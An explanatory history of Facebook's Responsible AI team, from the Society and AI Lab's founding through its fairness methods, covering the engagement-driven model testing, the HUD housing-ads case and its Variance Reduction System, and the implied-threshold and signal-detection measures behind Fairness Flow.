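# The Origins of Facebook's Responsible AI Team and Its Place within Facebook AI

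## Facebook's AI organisation before the team existed, 2012 to January 2018

The Responsible AI team was a central group inside Facebook's AI organisation that studied how the company's algorithms affected its users. It grew out of the Society and AI Lab, which the engineering director Joaquin Quiñonero Candela founded in April 2018, and took its later name in 2020, when the lab merged with a data privacy team. Most of its work concerned algorithmic bias, which is a systematic difference in how an algorithm treats different groups of people or how well it works for them. In *How Facebook got addicted to spreading misinformation*, the MIT Technology Review journalist Karen Hao (2021) gives the example of an advertising algorithm that shows certain job or housing offers to white people but not to minorities.

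Quiñonero Candela had spent the previous six years spreading machine learning through Facebook's products. By the time he began working on the technology's side effects, engineers all over the company, most of whom did not work for him, were building models.

### Models, ranking and production systems

Engineers build a machine-learning model by giving a learning algorithm a large record of past cases, rather than by writing each rule themselves. The algorithm adjusts a set of internal numbers until the model's guesses fit the record. A model trained on past ad clicks might detect that women click on ads for yoga leggings more often than men do, and it will then show more of those ads to women.

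*Applied Machine Learning at Facebook*, an engineering paper by Hazelwood, Bird and colleagues with figures up to December 2017, distinguishes training, when a model learns, from inference, when the finished model makes predictions about real users. Training typically took hours or days, but inference had to happen at once, and some Facebook products ran it tens of trillions of times a day. A model at the inference stage is part of a production system, meaning software running in a live product and affecting its users, as opposed to a research prototype.

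When Quiñonero Candela arrived in 2012, the two biggest uses of machine learning at Facebook were both ranking problems: which posts to put at the top of a user's News Feed, and which advertisements to show. He explains the method in Gradient Dissent's *Joaquin Candela — Definitions of Fairness*, a podcast interview. For each post that a user might see, several models each estimated the chance of one action, such as a click, a comment or a share. A formula then gave every kind of action a number of points and added up the results:

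score = (points for a click × chance of a click) + (points for a comment × chance of a comment) + (points for a share × chance of a share)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a click earns 1 point, a comment 5 and a share 10. A post with a 20% chance of a click and a 1% chance each of a comment and a share scores 0.35. A post with a 10% chance of a click, a 5% chance of a comment and a 3% chance of a share scores 0.65, so it goes higher in the feed. The models estimate only the probabilities. Someone at the company has to set the points, and different points could change the order of the same posts.

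Facebook treated engagement, meaning users' activity on the platform, such as clicks, comments and shares, as a measure of success. It tracked engagement with many metrics, including L6/7, the fraction of people who had logged in on six of the previous seven days.

### From advertisements to News Feed

Quiñonero Candela was born in Spain and grew up in Morocco. According to his biography at the Partnership on AI, an industry and civil-society body, he earned his doctorate at the Technical University of Denmark and held research posts in Germany before joining Microsoft Research. There he managed a team in Britain that used machine learning to get more people to click on ads in Bing, Microsoft's search engine. In March 2012 he visited a friend at Facebook's headquarters in California, and he signed an offer within a week. Facebook was about to go public. Its revenue was flat, as he remembers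 it, and predicting clicks better was one of the main ways to raise it.

The click-prediction system that Quiñonero Candela found had two stages. In the first, hundreds of decision trees, each a short series of questions about a case, sorted every case into categories. A simpler model, logistic regression, then learned a weight for each category and used the weights to calculate the probability of a click. The engineers retrained the trees only every few weeks, while the second stage kept learning from live data. Quiñonero Candela thought that a neural network would probably do better because it trains all its parts together.

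He put that improvement off because the delays bothered him more. An engineer's idea took six weeks to two months to become a working model in production. People ran experiments on their own servers, with settings that colleagues could not easily copy, and separate ads teams unknowingly repeated one another's work. He set the goal of shipping new models every week and had his engineers build the tools for it first. When his manager asked in late 2012 why the team was releasing so few models, he said it would slow down even more.

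Within a year, his engineers could build, train and test a new model in one week, Hao reports. In the summer of 2013 they began working with the team that ranked News Feed, where the same techniques could predict who would like or share a post. In *Introducing FBLearner Flow*, an engineering post of May 2016, Facebook gave a reason why speed had mattered so much. The largest gains in accuracy in its early work on ranking had often come from quick experiments and tuning, more than from switching to a fundamentally different algorithm.

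### FAIR and Applied Machine Learning

The results in News Feed, along with advances in AI research outside the company, caught the attention of Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and its chief technology officer, Mike Schroepfer. They decided to split the company's AI work between a laboratory and an applied group. The laboratory, Facebook AI Research (FAIR), would do fundamental research and publish it. In December 2013 they recruited Yann LeCun, a New York University professor and a pioneer of neural networks for recognising images, to lead FAIR. The applied group, Applied Machine Learning (AML), would bring machine learning into the products under Quiñonero Candela. Zuckerberg seated both teams next to his desk.

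Accounts differ on when AML began. Hao writes that Quiñonero Candela took charge of it three months after LeCun's recruitment, which would be about March 2014, and the copy of his career profile in Stackforce's *Joaquin Quiñonero Candela* gives February 2014. But his biography for a talk in Germany that August, in the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Examples of Machine Learning and Data Science at Facebook* (2014), still described him as managing Facebook's Advertising Optimization organisation. Stacey Higginbotham (2016) interviewed both him and Schroepfer for *Inside Facebook’s Biggest Artificial Intelligence Project Ever*, a Fortune feature that called AML "newly created" and dated its formation to September 2015.

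The early dates probably both come from Quiñonero Candela's recollection, while the evidence for a later start comes from sources written at the time. A speaker's biography can be out of date, but Higginbotham was writing only seven months after the event she describes. The accounts would be consistent if Quiñonero Candela took on the wider role in early 2014 and Facebook made AML a formal group in September 2015, but this is a guess. He has said that he never set out to build such a group.

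In April 2016 FAIR employed about 50 researchers and AML about 100 people. Quiñonero Candela described AML to Higginbotham as the commercial arm of FAIR, through which research reached more than a billion users, although Schroepfer cautioned that not all of FAIR's research would reach a product. By then AML had replaced Microsoft's translation service with Facebook's own models, which translated two billion News Feed items a day. Quiñonero Candela had chosen the structure because he felt that at Microsoft each new algorithm had stayed inside one team.

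The two groups also used different software. Researchers worked mainly in PyTorch, a framework that made experiments easy to change and inspect, while products ran on Caffe2, which was faster but less flexible. According to Hazelwood and colleagues, a 30% loss of performance was tolerable in exploratory research but not in a live product. Moving a promising model from research to production had traditionally meant rewriting its training code. In late 2017, Facebook and several partners introduced a common format to make the transfer easier.

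### FBLearner Flow and the engagement test

AML's most important product was FBLearner Flow, an internal platform that other engineers used to train models. Facebook began work on it in late 2014. Engineers started from a workflow, a ready-made sequence of steps that split the data into training and test sets, trained the model, measured its errors and made predictions. The platform identified which steps were independent and ran them at the same time on different machines. It also produced a form for entering the settings, kept a searchable record of earlier experiments, and let engineers send a finished model into production from the same screen.

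Most users therefore never had to write their own workflow. Fewer than 150 people had written one by May 2016, when more than a quarter of Facebook's engineers were using the platform. Engineers had trained over a million models on it, and the company's prediction service was making more than six million predictions a second. Higginbotham reports that about 750 engineers in 40 product teams were using the platform that March. Quiñonero Candela told the company's developer conference in April that teams were running 50 times as many AI experiments a day as a year earlier.

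Andrew Moore, then dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, doubted that one platform could serve a whole company. He told Higginbotham that large firms kept building such platforms and finding that each application needed something different. Facebook seems largely to have avoided this problem, since Hazelwood and colleagues report that most of its machine-learning training ran through the FBLearner tools by the end of 2017. Engineers with little AI experience could now train a model and release it within days.

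Krishna Gade, the engineering manager for News Feed from 2016 to 2018, described to Hao how the company decided which of its many new models to keep. A team trained a model on FBLearner, tested it on a small subset of users, and measured the change in likes, comments, shares and other signs of engagement. If engagement fell too far, the team discarded the model. Otherwise it released the model to everyone and kept monitoring engagement. Every few days, Gade's engineers received an alert that likes or comments were down, looked for the cause, and decided whether a model needed retraining. The same test applied to models for catching posts that broke Facebook's rules, so a model meant to reduce harm could be discarded if it reduced engagement too much.

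A test of this kind can miss harm to a small group, because the average over all users may rise while that group gets worse service. Facebook had already met a version of this problem with its real-name policy, which upset transgender users, Native Americans whose names did not fit Western formats, and victims of abuse who needed privacy. Schroepfer told Higginbotham that by 2016 the company was dividing its data differently so that averages would not hide smaller populations. He was talking about product launches in general, and his remark does not establish that anyone was checking individual models for bias.

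Likes and shares also do not show whether a post was true or harmful. In an internal presentation in 2016, the Facebook researcher Monica Lee said that 64% of all joins to extremist groups were due to the company's recommendation tools. The Wall Street Journal later reviewed the presentation, and Hao quotes it. The following year Chris Cox, the chief product officer, set up a task force to find out whether maximising engagement contributed to political polarisation. It found a correlation, which does not prove causation. It also found that reducing polarisation would lower engagement, so the remedies were likely to do badly on the test Facebook used to decide which models to release.

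### The January 2018 reorganisation

Until January 2018, FAIR and AML each reported to Schroepfer. LeCun told Quartz that Schroepfer no longer had the time because much more of the company now depended on AI, and that someone had to oversee research, development and the connection with products. Facebook hired Jérôme Pesenti, who had led development of the Watson system at IBM, as its first vice president of AI. LeCun and Quiñonero Candela would report to Pesenti, and Pesenti to Schroepfer. LeCun stopped managing FAIR day to day and became chief AI scientist, but kept control of FAIR's research direction.

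SiliconANGLE's *AI research guru Yann LeCun shifts role at Facebook* (2018) called Pesenti a replacement for LeCun, and Quartz also wrote that Facebook had replaced him. LeCun objected. Analytics India Magazine's *Why Did Facebook Shake Up Its AI Research Team?* paraphrases him as saying that the vice president's post was new, that Pesenti was not succeeding him as director of FAIR, and that the management changes had taken place months before. A Facebook spokesman cited in Chloe Aiello's CNBC article *Facebook hires the scientist who helped build IBM Watson* confirmed that the post was new and that LeCun was leaving the directorship. LeCun was right that Pesenti's job was different from his own old one and larger, but LeCun had still stopped running the laboratory.

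AML changed more than FAIR did. Its infrastructure group, which had helped keep translation, tagging and ranking fast enough for live use, moved to the company's main infrastructure division. The remaining staff were to work more closely with FAIR on long-term projects to turn research into products. The new organisation, Facebook AI, kept fundamental and applied work under one executive until 2022, when the company, by then renamed Meta, decentralised it (Meta, 2022).

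Even so, Pesenti did not manage most of the people who built Facebook's models. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, he told Matt Turck in the interview *Facebook as an AI company* that thousands of engineers and researchers at Facebook spent most of their time on machine learning. Most of the AI research took place in his organisation, he said, and some of his staff shared goals with the product teams, but "there are more ML engineers outside of my team than within." The engineers outside his team answered to the managers of the products they worked on. A central team under Pesenti could build tools for them and advise them, but had no direct authority over them.

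## The Society and AI Lab and its turn to bias, 2018 to 2019

On 23 March 2018, two months after the reorganisation that placed him under Pesenti, Quiñonero Candela was due to speak at a conference about AI, ethics and privacy at Facebook. Days earlier, the public had learned that Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that worked on Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign, had secretly taken the personal data of tens of millions of Americans from their Facebook accounts. Quiñonero Candela considered cancelling but went. He later recalled to Hao that he told the audience he had just had his hardest five days at the company.

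Schroepfer then asked him to start a team to examine the societal impact of Facebook's algorithms. Hao calls the directive "a little vague", and it left Quiñonero Candela free to choose his own problems. The group named itself the Society and AI Lab (SAIL). Hao places Schroepfer's request after months of public apologies by Zuckerberg, but she also dates the lab's creation to April 2018. If April is right, Schroepfer made the request within about six weeks of the scandal.

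SAIL began with five people from different parts of the company, all interested in how algorithms affect society. FAIR, the research laboratory, grew from about 130 people that January to about 170 by July, an increase of about 40 people, or eight times SAIL's staff.

Quiñonero Candela, who had spent his career making predictions more accurate, now read research on algorithmic fairness and books on ethical engineering, and talked to civil rights experts and moral philosophers. Much of the research getting attention at the time was about bias. One well-known study found that an algorithm rated Black defendants as more likely to be rearrested than white defendants whose offences were as serious or worse.

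### Fairness Flow at the F8 conference

Isabel Kloumann, a research scientist and one of the five founders, came from Facebook's core data science team and brought an early version of a tool for measuring bias in AI models. On 2 May 2018 she presented it as Fairness Flow at F8, Facebook's annual developer conference. SAIL was then at most about a month old, and Facebook had created the tool within the previous year, according to The Ringer (2018), so the company's work on fairness almost certainly began before the lab existed.

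The first test concerned job recommendations. Kloumann said that Facebook had used Fairness Flow to examine the diversity of the data behind its jobs algorithm. It had also used the tool to compare the quality of the recommendations for men and women, and for people over and under 40, the age at which US federal law begins to protect workers from age discrimination. Quartz reported that Facebook did not say whether the test had found bias or led to any changes. The company also did not explain why it had started with jobs.

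Accounts of the test differ on which algorithm it covered. The Ringer describes a job board for Facebook's own use, while Quartz describes the system that matched job seekers with companies looking to hire. Quartz is probably right, because its description comes from a company spokesperson, and Kloumann's quote in The Ringer mentions only "job recommendations".

Facebook also told Quartz that it had worked on the tool with Stanford, the Center for Social Media Responsibility, the Brookings Institution and the Better Business Bureau's Institute for Marketplace Trust. Brookings said it had invited Facebook to roundtables for a forthcoming paper on algorithmic bias but had not worked specifically on the tool. The Institute for Marketplace Trust, which Facebook partly funded, said there were numerous calls and emails after those roundtables. Facebook's spokesperson confirmed that ideas from the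 roundtables had informed the tool's design.

Kloumann said her colleagues were working to extend Fairness Flow beyond jobs, to "the personal and societal implications of every product that we build". They had already connected it to the company's internal machine-learning platform, where any engineer could use it. The spokesperson was more cautious, telling Quartz that the tool was at an early stage and that its makers were still discussing with other teams where else to apply it. Digital Watch's *Facebook outlines its work on preventing bias in AI* reports that Facebook also announced at F8 that it had a special team for AI ethics.

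### Early plans and scarce resources

SAIL's members discussed other subjects besides bias in their first months. A former leader in the AI organisation, whom Hao does not name, attended some of the early meetings and remembered a proposal for reducing polarisation. It would use sentiment analysis, a form of machine learning that interprets the opinions in short pieces of text, to find comments expressing extreme views. Facebook would hide these comments by default rather than delete them, and readers could choose to reveal them.

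The members also discussed having SAIL begin by writing guidelines on what product teams should and should not do. They hoped it would later become the central hub where the company evaluated its AI projects and stopped those that broke the guidelines. This would have been a large change at a company where product teams used the engagement test to decide which models to release.

SAIL received few resources, and many of its ideas stayed academic. Former employees told Hao that work that didn't directly improve Facebook's growth had trouble getting support or money. The lab was not trying to increase growth, and some of its proposals would have hindered growth. For example, hiding extreme comments would probably have reduced the number of replies to them, which would have counted as a loss in the engagement test.

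Employees' performance reviews and salaries also depended on completing projects, so they learned to drop those that met resistance from above. A former AI researcher who joined Facebook in 2018 gave an example, though Hao does not say he worked in SAIL. His team found that people who tended to post or engage with melancholy content could easily end up seeing more and more negative material. The team proposed that the ranking models stop optimising for these users' engagement alone, but the company's leaders hesitated. A Facebook spokesperson said she could find no documentation of the proposal.

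The evidence that SAIL lacked support comes from anonymous former employees, and Hao gives no budget figures. Their explanation is still plausible, because it fits what Krishna Gade, the former News Feed engineering manager, said on the record about the engagement test.

### The meeting of 20 September 2018

The lab's position changed after a political dispute it had no part in. In late August 2018, before the US midterm elections, Trump and other Republican leaders stepped up their accusations that Facebook, Twitter and Google were biased against conservatives. They claimed in particular that Facebook's moderators suppressed conservative posts more than liberal ones, a charge that Hao writes was later debunked. A tweet by Trump helped spread the hashtag #StopTheBias.

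Three weeks after the tweet, on 20 September, Zuckerberg met Quiñonero Candela for the first time since SAIL's creation. According to Hao, Zuckerberg wanted to know everything Quiñonero Candela had learned about AI bias and how to remove it from the models that moderated content. By the end of the meeting, bias was Quiñonero Candela's top priority. He also gained more money and a larger team.

A complaint of bias against conservatives had prompted the new work. The team would build on Kloumann's tool to measure and correct that alleged bias, and also to look for other kinds of bias in most of the models on the platform. Facebook was running thousands of models by then, and engineers had measured almost none of them for bias. Four months after F8, Fairness Flow was open to any engineer, but presumably few had used it.

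Rachad Alao joined in April 2019 as engineering director. He told Hao that the company's leaders had been "very, very pushy about making sure we scale this aggressively". This is the only on-the-record statement about pressure from Facebook's leaders, but Alao joined almost seven months after the meeting. Hao gives no source for her account of the meeting. Facebook did not let her interview Zuckerberg. She interviewed Quiñonero Candela at length but does not attribute the account to him.

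Facebook's public statements also turned to bias. In *Day 2 of F8 2019* (2019), a conference summary, the company warned that AI can "reflect and amplify bias" and promised to build fairness practices into every step of product development.

### Competing explanations for the focus on bias

Hao believes Facebook's leaders chose to work on bias to protect the company's growth. In her account, the Republican accusations threatened to drive away conservative users and invite regulation by a Republican government. Joel Kaplan, the vice president of global public policy and the company's highest-ranking Republican, had advised Zuckerberg to be cautious after Trump's election. Schroepfer also expected Congress to pass laws against algorithmic discrimination soon, so Facebook would need to make progress on bias in any case. Work on bias could address both the accusations and the expected laws without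 changing the ranking models that kept people engaged.

Facebook denied that growth or the prospect of new laws had driven the work. A spokesperson told Hao that the company had built the team "because it was the right thing to do". Even if that was why Facebook founded the team in April, the company could have had other reasons for the priorities it set in September.

Kloumann and her colleague Jonathan Tannen gave a somewhat different history in Facebook's *How we're using Fairness Flow to help build AI that works better* (2021), writing that the company had created the team to advance the field of AI fairness and spread such work through the company. In Hao's account, the team's original purpose was societal impact in general. The post appeared less than three weeks after her article, when the team had already concentrated on bias for more than two years. The talk of polarisation in SAIL's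 early meetings supports Hao's version, although her source for it is anonymous. But Kloumann's tool shows that interest in bias predated Trump's tweet.

Hao's claim about motive is an inference from the order of events, earlier reporting about Zuckerberg's dealings with Republicans, and what employees told her about growth. The timing partly supports her. Zuckerberg did not meet the head of SAIL in its first five months, and when he did, he asked about content moderation, the subject of the Republican complaints. But this is better evidence that the complaints prompted the meeting than that he was thinking of growth.

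Facebook also faced a legal threat, which began earlier than Hao's account suggests. She describes trouble with the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) as arriving a few months after the meeting. HUD's complaint about discriminatory housing ads dates from 13 August 2018, two weeks before the hashtag spread and more than five weeks before the meeting. ProPublica reports that the National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil rights group, had sued Facebook over similar practices in March, before SAIL began. Facebook's leaders could therefore have worried about discrimination by algorithms under existing law. Hao does not report that anyone raised the housing complaint on 20 September, and it concerned race, sex and other characteristics protected by housing law, not political opinion.

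### The housing-ads case

HUD charged Facebook on 28 March 2019 with violating the Fair Housing Act, which bans discrimination in housing and housing advertisements. Part of the charge concerned the targeting options Facebook offered advertisers. According to HUD (2019), advertisers could exclude parents, people born outside the United States or people interested in Hispanic culture. They could also show an ad only to men or only to women, and exclude neighbourhoods by drawing a red line around them on a map.

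The other part concerned delivery, Facebook's own choice of which people in the advertiser's target audience saw an ad. HUD alleged that Facebook's machine-learning systems grouped users by their behaviour to predict how they would respond to an ad. The groups could end up matching race or sex, even if the advertiser had asked for a broad audience. Quiñonero Candela had come to Facebook to improve this kind of prediction.

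Facebook had just settled with the National Fair Housing Alliance, the American Civil Liberties Union and other groups. The ACLU (2019) said the settlement would remove discriminatory targeting options for housing, employment and credit ads, and so address many of the practices in HUD's charge. The dispute over ad delivery remained. In April 2019 Facebook chose to have a federal court decide the case, but then agreed with the government to postpone the filing deadline while they negotiated.

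They settled three years later. Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), filed with the government's complaint on 21 June 2022, Meta denied any wrongdoing and paid a civil penalty of $115,054. This was the highest penalty the Fair Housing Act allowed at the time, according to the department's online summary of the case. Meta also agreed to stop using a tool that aimed housing ads at people who resembled an advertiser's existing customers, and to build a system to correct ad delivery. The court approved the agreement on 27 June.

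Meta called the result the Variance Reduction System. It compares the people who could have seen an ad with the people who did, using a measure called variance. For sex, the calculation is:

variance = ½ × (|eligible share of men − actual share of men| + |eligible share of women − actual share of women|)

A group's eligible share is its share of all the impressions, or ad showings, that the targeted users received from any advertiser in the previous 30 days. Its actual share is its share of this one ad's impressions. Suppose men and women each have an eligible share of 50%, but men receive 65% of an ad's impressions. The variance is ½ × (0.15 + 0.15), or 15%, the fraction of impressions that would have to move from men to women to match the eligible shares. The system makes a similar calculation for race, which Meta estimates from surnames and ZIP codes.

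The system reduces the variance by changing Meta's bids for each advertiser in the automatic auctions that decide which ad a user sees. A higher bid makes the ad more likely to win. Among housing ads with at least 1,000 impressions, Meta had to keep the variance at or below 10% in 91.7% of ads for sex and in 81% of ads for estimated race. Meta voluntarily extended the system to employment and credit ads. The outside reviewer, the consultancy Guidehouse, verified that Meta had met its targets from May to August 2024.

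Meeting the targets did not necessarily give more people a chance to see the ads. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, ran the same ad in paired campaigns, one with the system and one without. The system reduced variance but raised the cost of reaching each person, so an advertiser with a fixed budget reached fewer people. They also tested dividing the advertiser's budget between groups, which reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, at a lower cost.

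They also criticised the targets for counting impressions rather than people. In *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, Ebadolahi (2025) gives the extreme case of a platform that shows an ad once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman. The variance can be zero, although 100 times as many men have seen the ad. Small and large ads also count equally, so Meta could meet the targets without correcting its largest campaigns. Guidehouse could not easily detect such problems because it worked from totals that Meta supplied and received no information about costs.

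The settlement's four-year term ran until 27 June 2026. Under the version of Meta's *Special Ad Categories* updated on 21 May 2026, US housing advertisers still could not select an audience by age, sex or ZIP code. These targeting restrictions come partly from the separate 2019 agreement with the civil rights groups. ConductAtlas (2026), a website that tracks changes to company policies, recorded that Meta's guidance on these ad categories was still online on 30 August. The rules govern what advertisers may choose, so they do not show whether Meta still corrects the delivery of housing ads now that the original term has ended.

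## How the team measured fairness in working products, 2018 to 2021

After the September 2018 meeting, the Society and AI Lab had to look for bias in thousands of models, so it had to decide what would count as bias. A model can flag one group's posts more often than another's, make more mistakes about them, or act on weaker evidence against them. Correcting one of these differences often creates another.

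The team set out its approach in *Fairness On The Ground* (Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues, 2021), a paper with sixteen authors, including Quiñonero Candela and Kloumann. The paper separated questions about what a system ought to do from measurements of what it does. Facebook (2021) published a summary on 11 March, the day Hao's article appeared.

### Product, policy and implementation

Bakalar and colleagues examine fairness at three levels. At the product level, they consider the product's goals and whose interests should come first when users' interests conflict. At the policy level, they consider the company's rules, for example whether a ban on some behaviour covers harms that only certain groups suffer. At the implementation level, they ask whether models and human reviewers apply those rules to everyone by the same standard.

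The separation helps a company send each problem to people who can fix it. Policy staff can rewrite a rule that is too narrow, and engineers can repair a faulty model, but only a product's leaders can change its goals. It also keeps engineers from making a value choice by accident. They can use statistics to measure how a system trades one person's harm against another's, but not to determine which trade is right, so an engineer who simply picks a fairness formula is making that value choice.

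In his Gradient Dissent interview, published as Weights & Biases' *Joaquin Candela*, Quiñonero Candela said that engineers should raise such questions but not answer them. He described three readings of fairness:

- **Minimum quality:** the system works well enough for every group, even if it works better for some. A face detector might have to reach a set accuracy for every skin tone.
- **Equality:** the system treats every group by the same standard.
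- **Equity:** the system gives extra help or protection to groups that have suffered more in the past.

He considered equity the hardest because someone has to decide how much extra help is fair, and he left that decision to each product's leaders.

The paper's detailed method covers only implementation. Ellery Roberts Biddle of Ranking Digital Rights, a nonprofit that studies technology companies, asked Hao whether recommending extremist groups would be fair if everyone got the recommendation. The method leaves this kind of question open, because a model could pass every test of implementation and still recommend such groups to everyone.

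### Two kinds of error and the implied threshold

A system that makes yes-or-no decisions can be wrong in two ways. A false positive is a case it wrongly treats as positive, such as a harmless post it removes as bullying. A false negative is a positive case it misses, such as a bullying post it leaves up. The cost ratio, c, is how many times worse a false negative is than a false positive.

Bakalar and colleagues explain the method with a doctor who must decide which patients should have chemotherapy. A false positive means needless treatment, and a false negative means an untreated cancer. Suppose the doctor, after consulting experts and patients, decides that an untreated cancer is four times worse, so c = 4. If a patient has cancer with probability p, the expected cost of treatment is 1 − p, and the expected cost of no treatment is c × p. Treatment is the better choice when c × p is greater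 than 1 − p, which means when:

p > 1 / (1 + c)

With c = 4, the doctor should treat anyone whose risk is above 20%. The paper reaches the same formula with calculus, by finding the cut-off that minimizes false positives plus c times false negatives. The number of patients near the cut-off cancels out, so the answer does not depend on how common the disease is in a group. Bakalar and colleagues use the term "implied threshold" for the probability that a case is truly positive at the exact score where the system begins to act.

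Their invented patients include 34 women, of whom 26% have cancer, and 32 men, of whom 22% do:

| Risk of cancer | Women (with cancer) | Men (with cancer) | Decision when c = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 10 (1) | 10 (1) | Do not treat |
| 1 in 6 | 6 (1) | 12 (2) | Do not treat |
| 1 in 4 | 8 (2) | 4 (1) | Treat |
| 1 in 2 | 10 (5) | 6 (3) | Treat |

The doctor applies the same 20% rule to everyone but misses two of the women's nine cancers (22%) and three of the men's seven (43%). The gap arises because a larger share of the men with cancer are in the low-risk categories.

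### Why the team did not equalise error rates

Many researchers would call the treatment rule unfair because it misses a larger share of the men's cancers. The doctor could almost close the gap by no longer treating the eight women with a 1 in 4 risk. The share of women's cancers missed would rise to 44%, and no man would be better off. The doctor could instead treat the twelve men with a 1 in 6 risk. This would catch two more cancers, but ten healthy men would have chemotherapy. When one missed cancer counts as much as four needless treatments, that is a worse result for the men.

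Different thresholds are right when the harm from errors differs between groups. If the cancer were more aggressive in women, so that c was 6 for them, their threshold would fall to about 14%. The doctor would then also treat the women with a 1 in 6 risk and miss only one of their nine cancers. The gap between women and men would grow, but both groups would get the treatment that was best for them.

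In content moderation, wrongly removing a post usually harms its author, while missing spam harms readers. If a company decides that removing a good post is ten times worse than missing spam, c is 0.1, and the company should remove only posts with at least a 91% chance of being spam. Bakalar and colleagues leave this choice to the product and policy levels. At those levels, a company could also decide that mistakes about one group's posts do more harm and set a different threshold for that group.

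They then consider two groups of users, one of which posts more bullying. Equal error rates would normally require a more lenient threshold for that group, as if its bullying did less harm. Error rates also depend on how many easy cases each group posts. A system correctly handles harmless messages like "Happy birthday!", so a group that sends many of them will have a lower false positive rate, even if the system is no more accurate on that group's borderline posts.

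Bad actors could exploit a rule that equalised false negative rates across groups. They could flood the platform with obvious harassment, which the system would easily catch, and so lower their group's rate. To raise it back to the level of other groups, the company would have to apply a more lenient threshold and leave up more of their less obvious harassment.

These are good reasons not to make equal error rates a general rule, but equal thresholds can hide a different problem. If a medical test works badly for men, many men with cancer will get low risk scores, and the doctor will miss them even though the same 20% rule applies to everyone. So a company also needs to check how well its model separates positive from negative cases in each group.

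### From the formula to Fairness Flow

Fairness Flow, the toolkit that grew out of Kloumann's early tool, includes checks of both kinds. Facebook describes its core as a Python programming library. An engineer supplies a model's predictions, the correct answers, the group each person belongs to, and weights that correct for how the sample was drawn. The software divides the data by group, counts the examples in each, and calculates how accurate the predictions are and whether they are systematically too high or too low. It produces a report explaining the results and their statistical confidence, and can store the measurements for regular monitoring.

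The guidelines that come with the tool list four definitions of fairness, according to Hao. An engineer testing speech recognition, for example, could require equal accuracy for all accents or a minimum accuracy for each.

Measuring the implied threshold takes an extra step because a model's score is often not a true probability. A score of 0.8 might correspond to a 60% chance that a post breaks the rules. Few posts have exactly the cut-off score, so engineers have to look at posts on either side of it. Bakalar and colleagues fit a straight line through the results, giving the most weight to posts closest to the cut-off, and take the line's value at the cut-off. A simple average would usually be too low, because harmless posts are far more common and most posts in that range have scores towards its lower end. A statistically significant difference between two groups' values shows that the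 system applies different standards to them.

The same calculation can reveal priorities that nobody chose deliberately. If a hospital treats women whose risk of cancer is at least 1 in 4 and men whose risk is at least 1 in 6, it is acting as though a missed cancer were three times as bad as needless treatment for women, but five times as bad for men. Its doctors may have a reason for this, or they may have overestimated men's risk.

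When a measurement reveals a problem, Bakalar and colleagues advise engineers to look for its cause, such as too little training data or a badly chosen prediction target. They advise against algorithms that force a fairness metric to be equal across groups, because these make the model less accurate and can hide the underlying fault.

### Checking the human labelers

All these tests need correct answers to compare with the model's predictions. A website can record whether someone clicked a button, but human labelers have to decide whether a post is bullying. If the labelers are stricter with one group, a model that learns from their decisions will be stricter with that group too. Facebook therefore has experts label a sample of the same posts and treats their decisions as the correct answers.

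Bakalar and colleagues use signal detection theory because error rates based on the experts' answers would bring back the problem of easy cases. The theory is a model of human decisions that researchers developed in the 1940s and 1950s and applied to tasks such as reading military radar. In this model, a labeler weighs the evidence that a post breaks the rules and reports the post if the evidence exceeds a personal threshold, t. The strength of the evidence follows a bell curve centred on zero for harmless posts, and a curve of the same shape centred on a higher value, d′ (pronounced "dee-prime"), for violating posts. The larger d′ is, the easier it is to tell the two kinds of post apart.

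The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless posts above t, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of violating posts below it. Both unknowns follow from these rates:

t = Φ⁻¹(1 − FPR)

d′ = t − Φ⁻¹(FNR)

Φ⁻¹ is the function that converts a share of a standard bell curve into a position on it. The final step combines t and d′ with φ, the share of all the group's posts that break the rules:

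implied threshold = 1 / (1 + ((1 − φ) / φ) × exp(−t × d′ + d′² / 2))

In an invented example, labelers wrongly report 5% of harmless posts and miss 20% of violating ones from each of two groups. For both groups, t is about 1.64 and d′ is about 2.49, but violating posts make up 10% of the first group's posts and 20% of the second's. The implied threshold is therefore about 0.23 for the first group and 0.40 for the second. Although the error rates are equal, the labelers are stricter with the first group, where they act as though a missed violation were about 3.3 times as bad as a false report, compared with about 1.5 times as bad in the second.

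The illustration also shows why someone might object to the method. Because t is the same for both groups, the labelers require equally strong evidence against every post. To equalise the implied thresholds, they would have to accept weaker evidence against the second group, whose members break the rules more often. Treating errors as equally serious would lead to this, but many people would think it unfair to an individual user who had done nothing wrong.

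Signal detection theory also gives wrong estimates if many posts are truly ambiguous, because it assumes that posts fall into only two overlapping categories. It also does not show why d′ is low for a group. The group's posts may be hard to judge, or labelers may be rushing because they do not care about mistakes that affect that group.

The experts can also be wrong or disagree. Os Keyes, an AI researcher at the University of Washington, told VentureBeat that Facebook was comparing labels with a single version of the truth, although labelers in Dubai, Germany and Kosovo might understand accuracy differently. Mike Cook of Queen Mary University of London objected that the tool could treat existing prejudice as fact. He said that if mostly men click on advertisements for technology jobs, a system that shows those jobs mainly to men could pass the tool's test.

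### India's election and the Portal camera

Facebook used Fairness Flow during India's 2019 general election, which had almost a billion eligible voters. The company could not hire enough people to review every post for false information or voter suppression, so it built a model, the civic classifier, to find posts about political and social issues for reviewers to check first. If the model scored posts in one language too low, speakers of that language would get too little protection.

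Quiñonero Candela said that caste and religion were among the most important divisions, but the team had no data on them and thought it risky for a company to hold any. The team used language and region as substitutes, covering roughly the 15 largest languages, as he remembered it. It first checked that each combination of language and region had enough labeled examples, then compared the labels with more reliable ones.

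Finally, the team checked the model's calibration, or whether its scores matched what reviewers would find. In every language, about 60% of posts with a score of 0.6 should be civic content. The team compared the groups over the whole range of scores because the scores decided the order of the review queue. Some languages could still get more reviewers if they had more posts that needed checking. This approach followed the equality reading of fairness. Under the equity reading, Facebook might have given extra protection to groups that had suffered more manipulation in the past.

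The work on Portal, Facebook's video-calling device, began outside Quiñonero Candela's team. Portal's camera was supposed to zoom in on whoever was speaking. Engadget's *Facebook has a three-part plan for making AI more 'inclusive'* reports that Lade Obamehinti, who led technical strategy for the augmented and virtual reality group, noticed a problem while using an early version. According to WIRED's *Facebook Is Finding Problems With Artificial Intelligence Too*, the camera focused on a white male colleague while Obamehinti, who is Black, was describing her breakfast.

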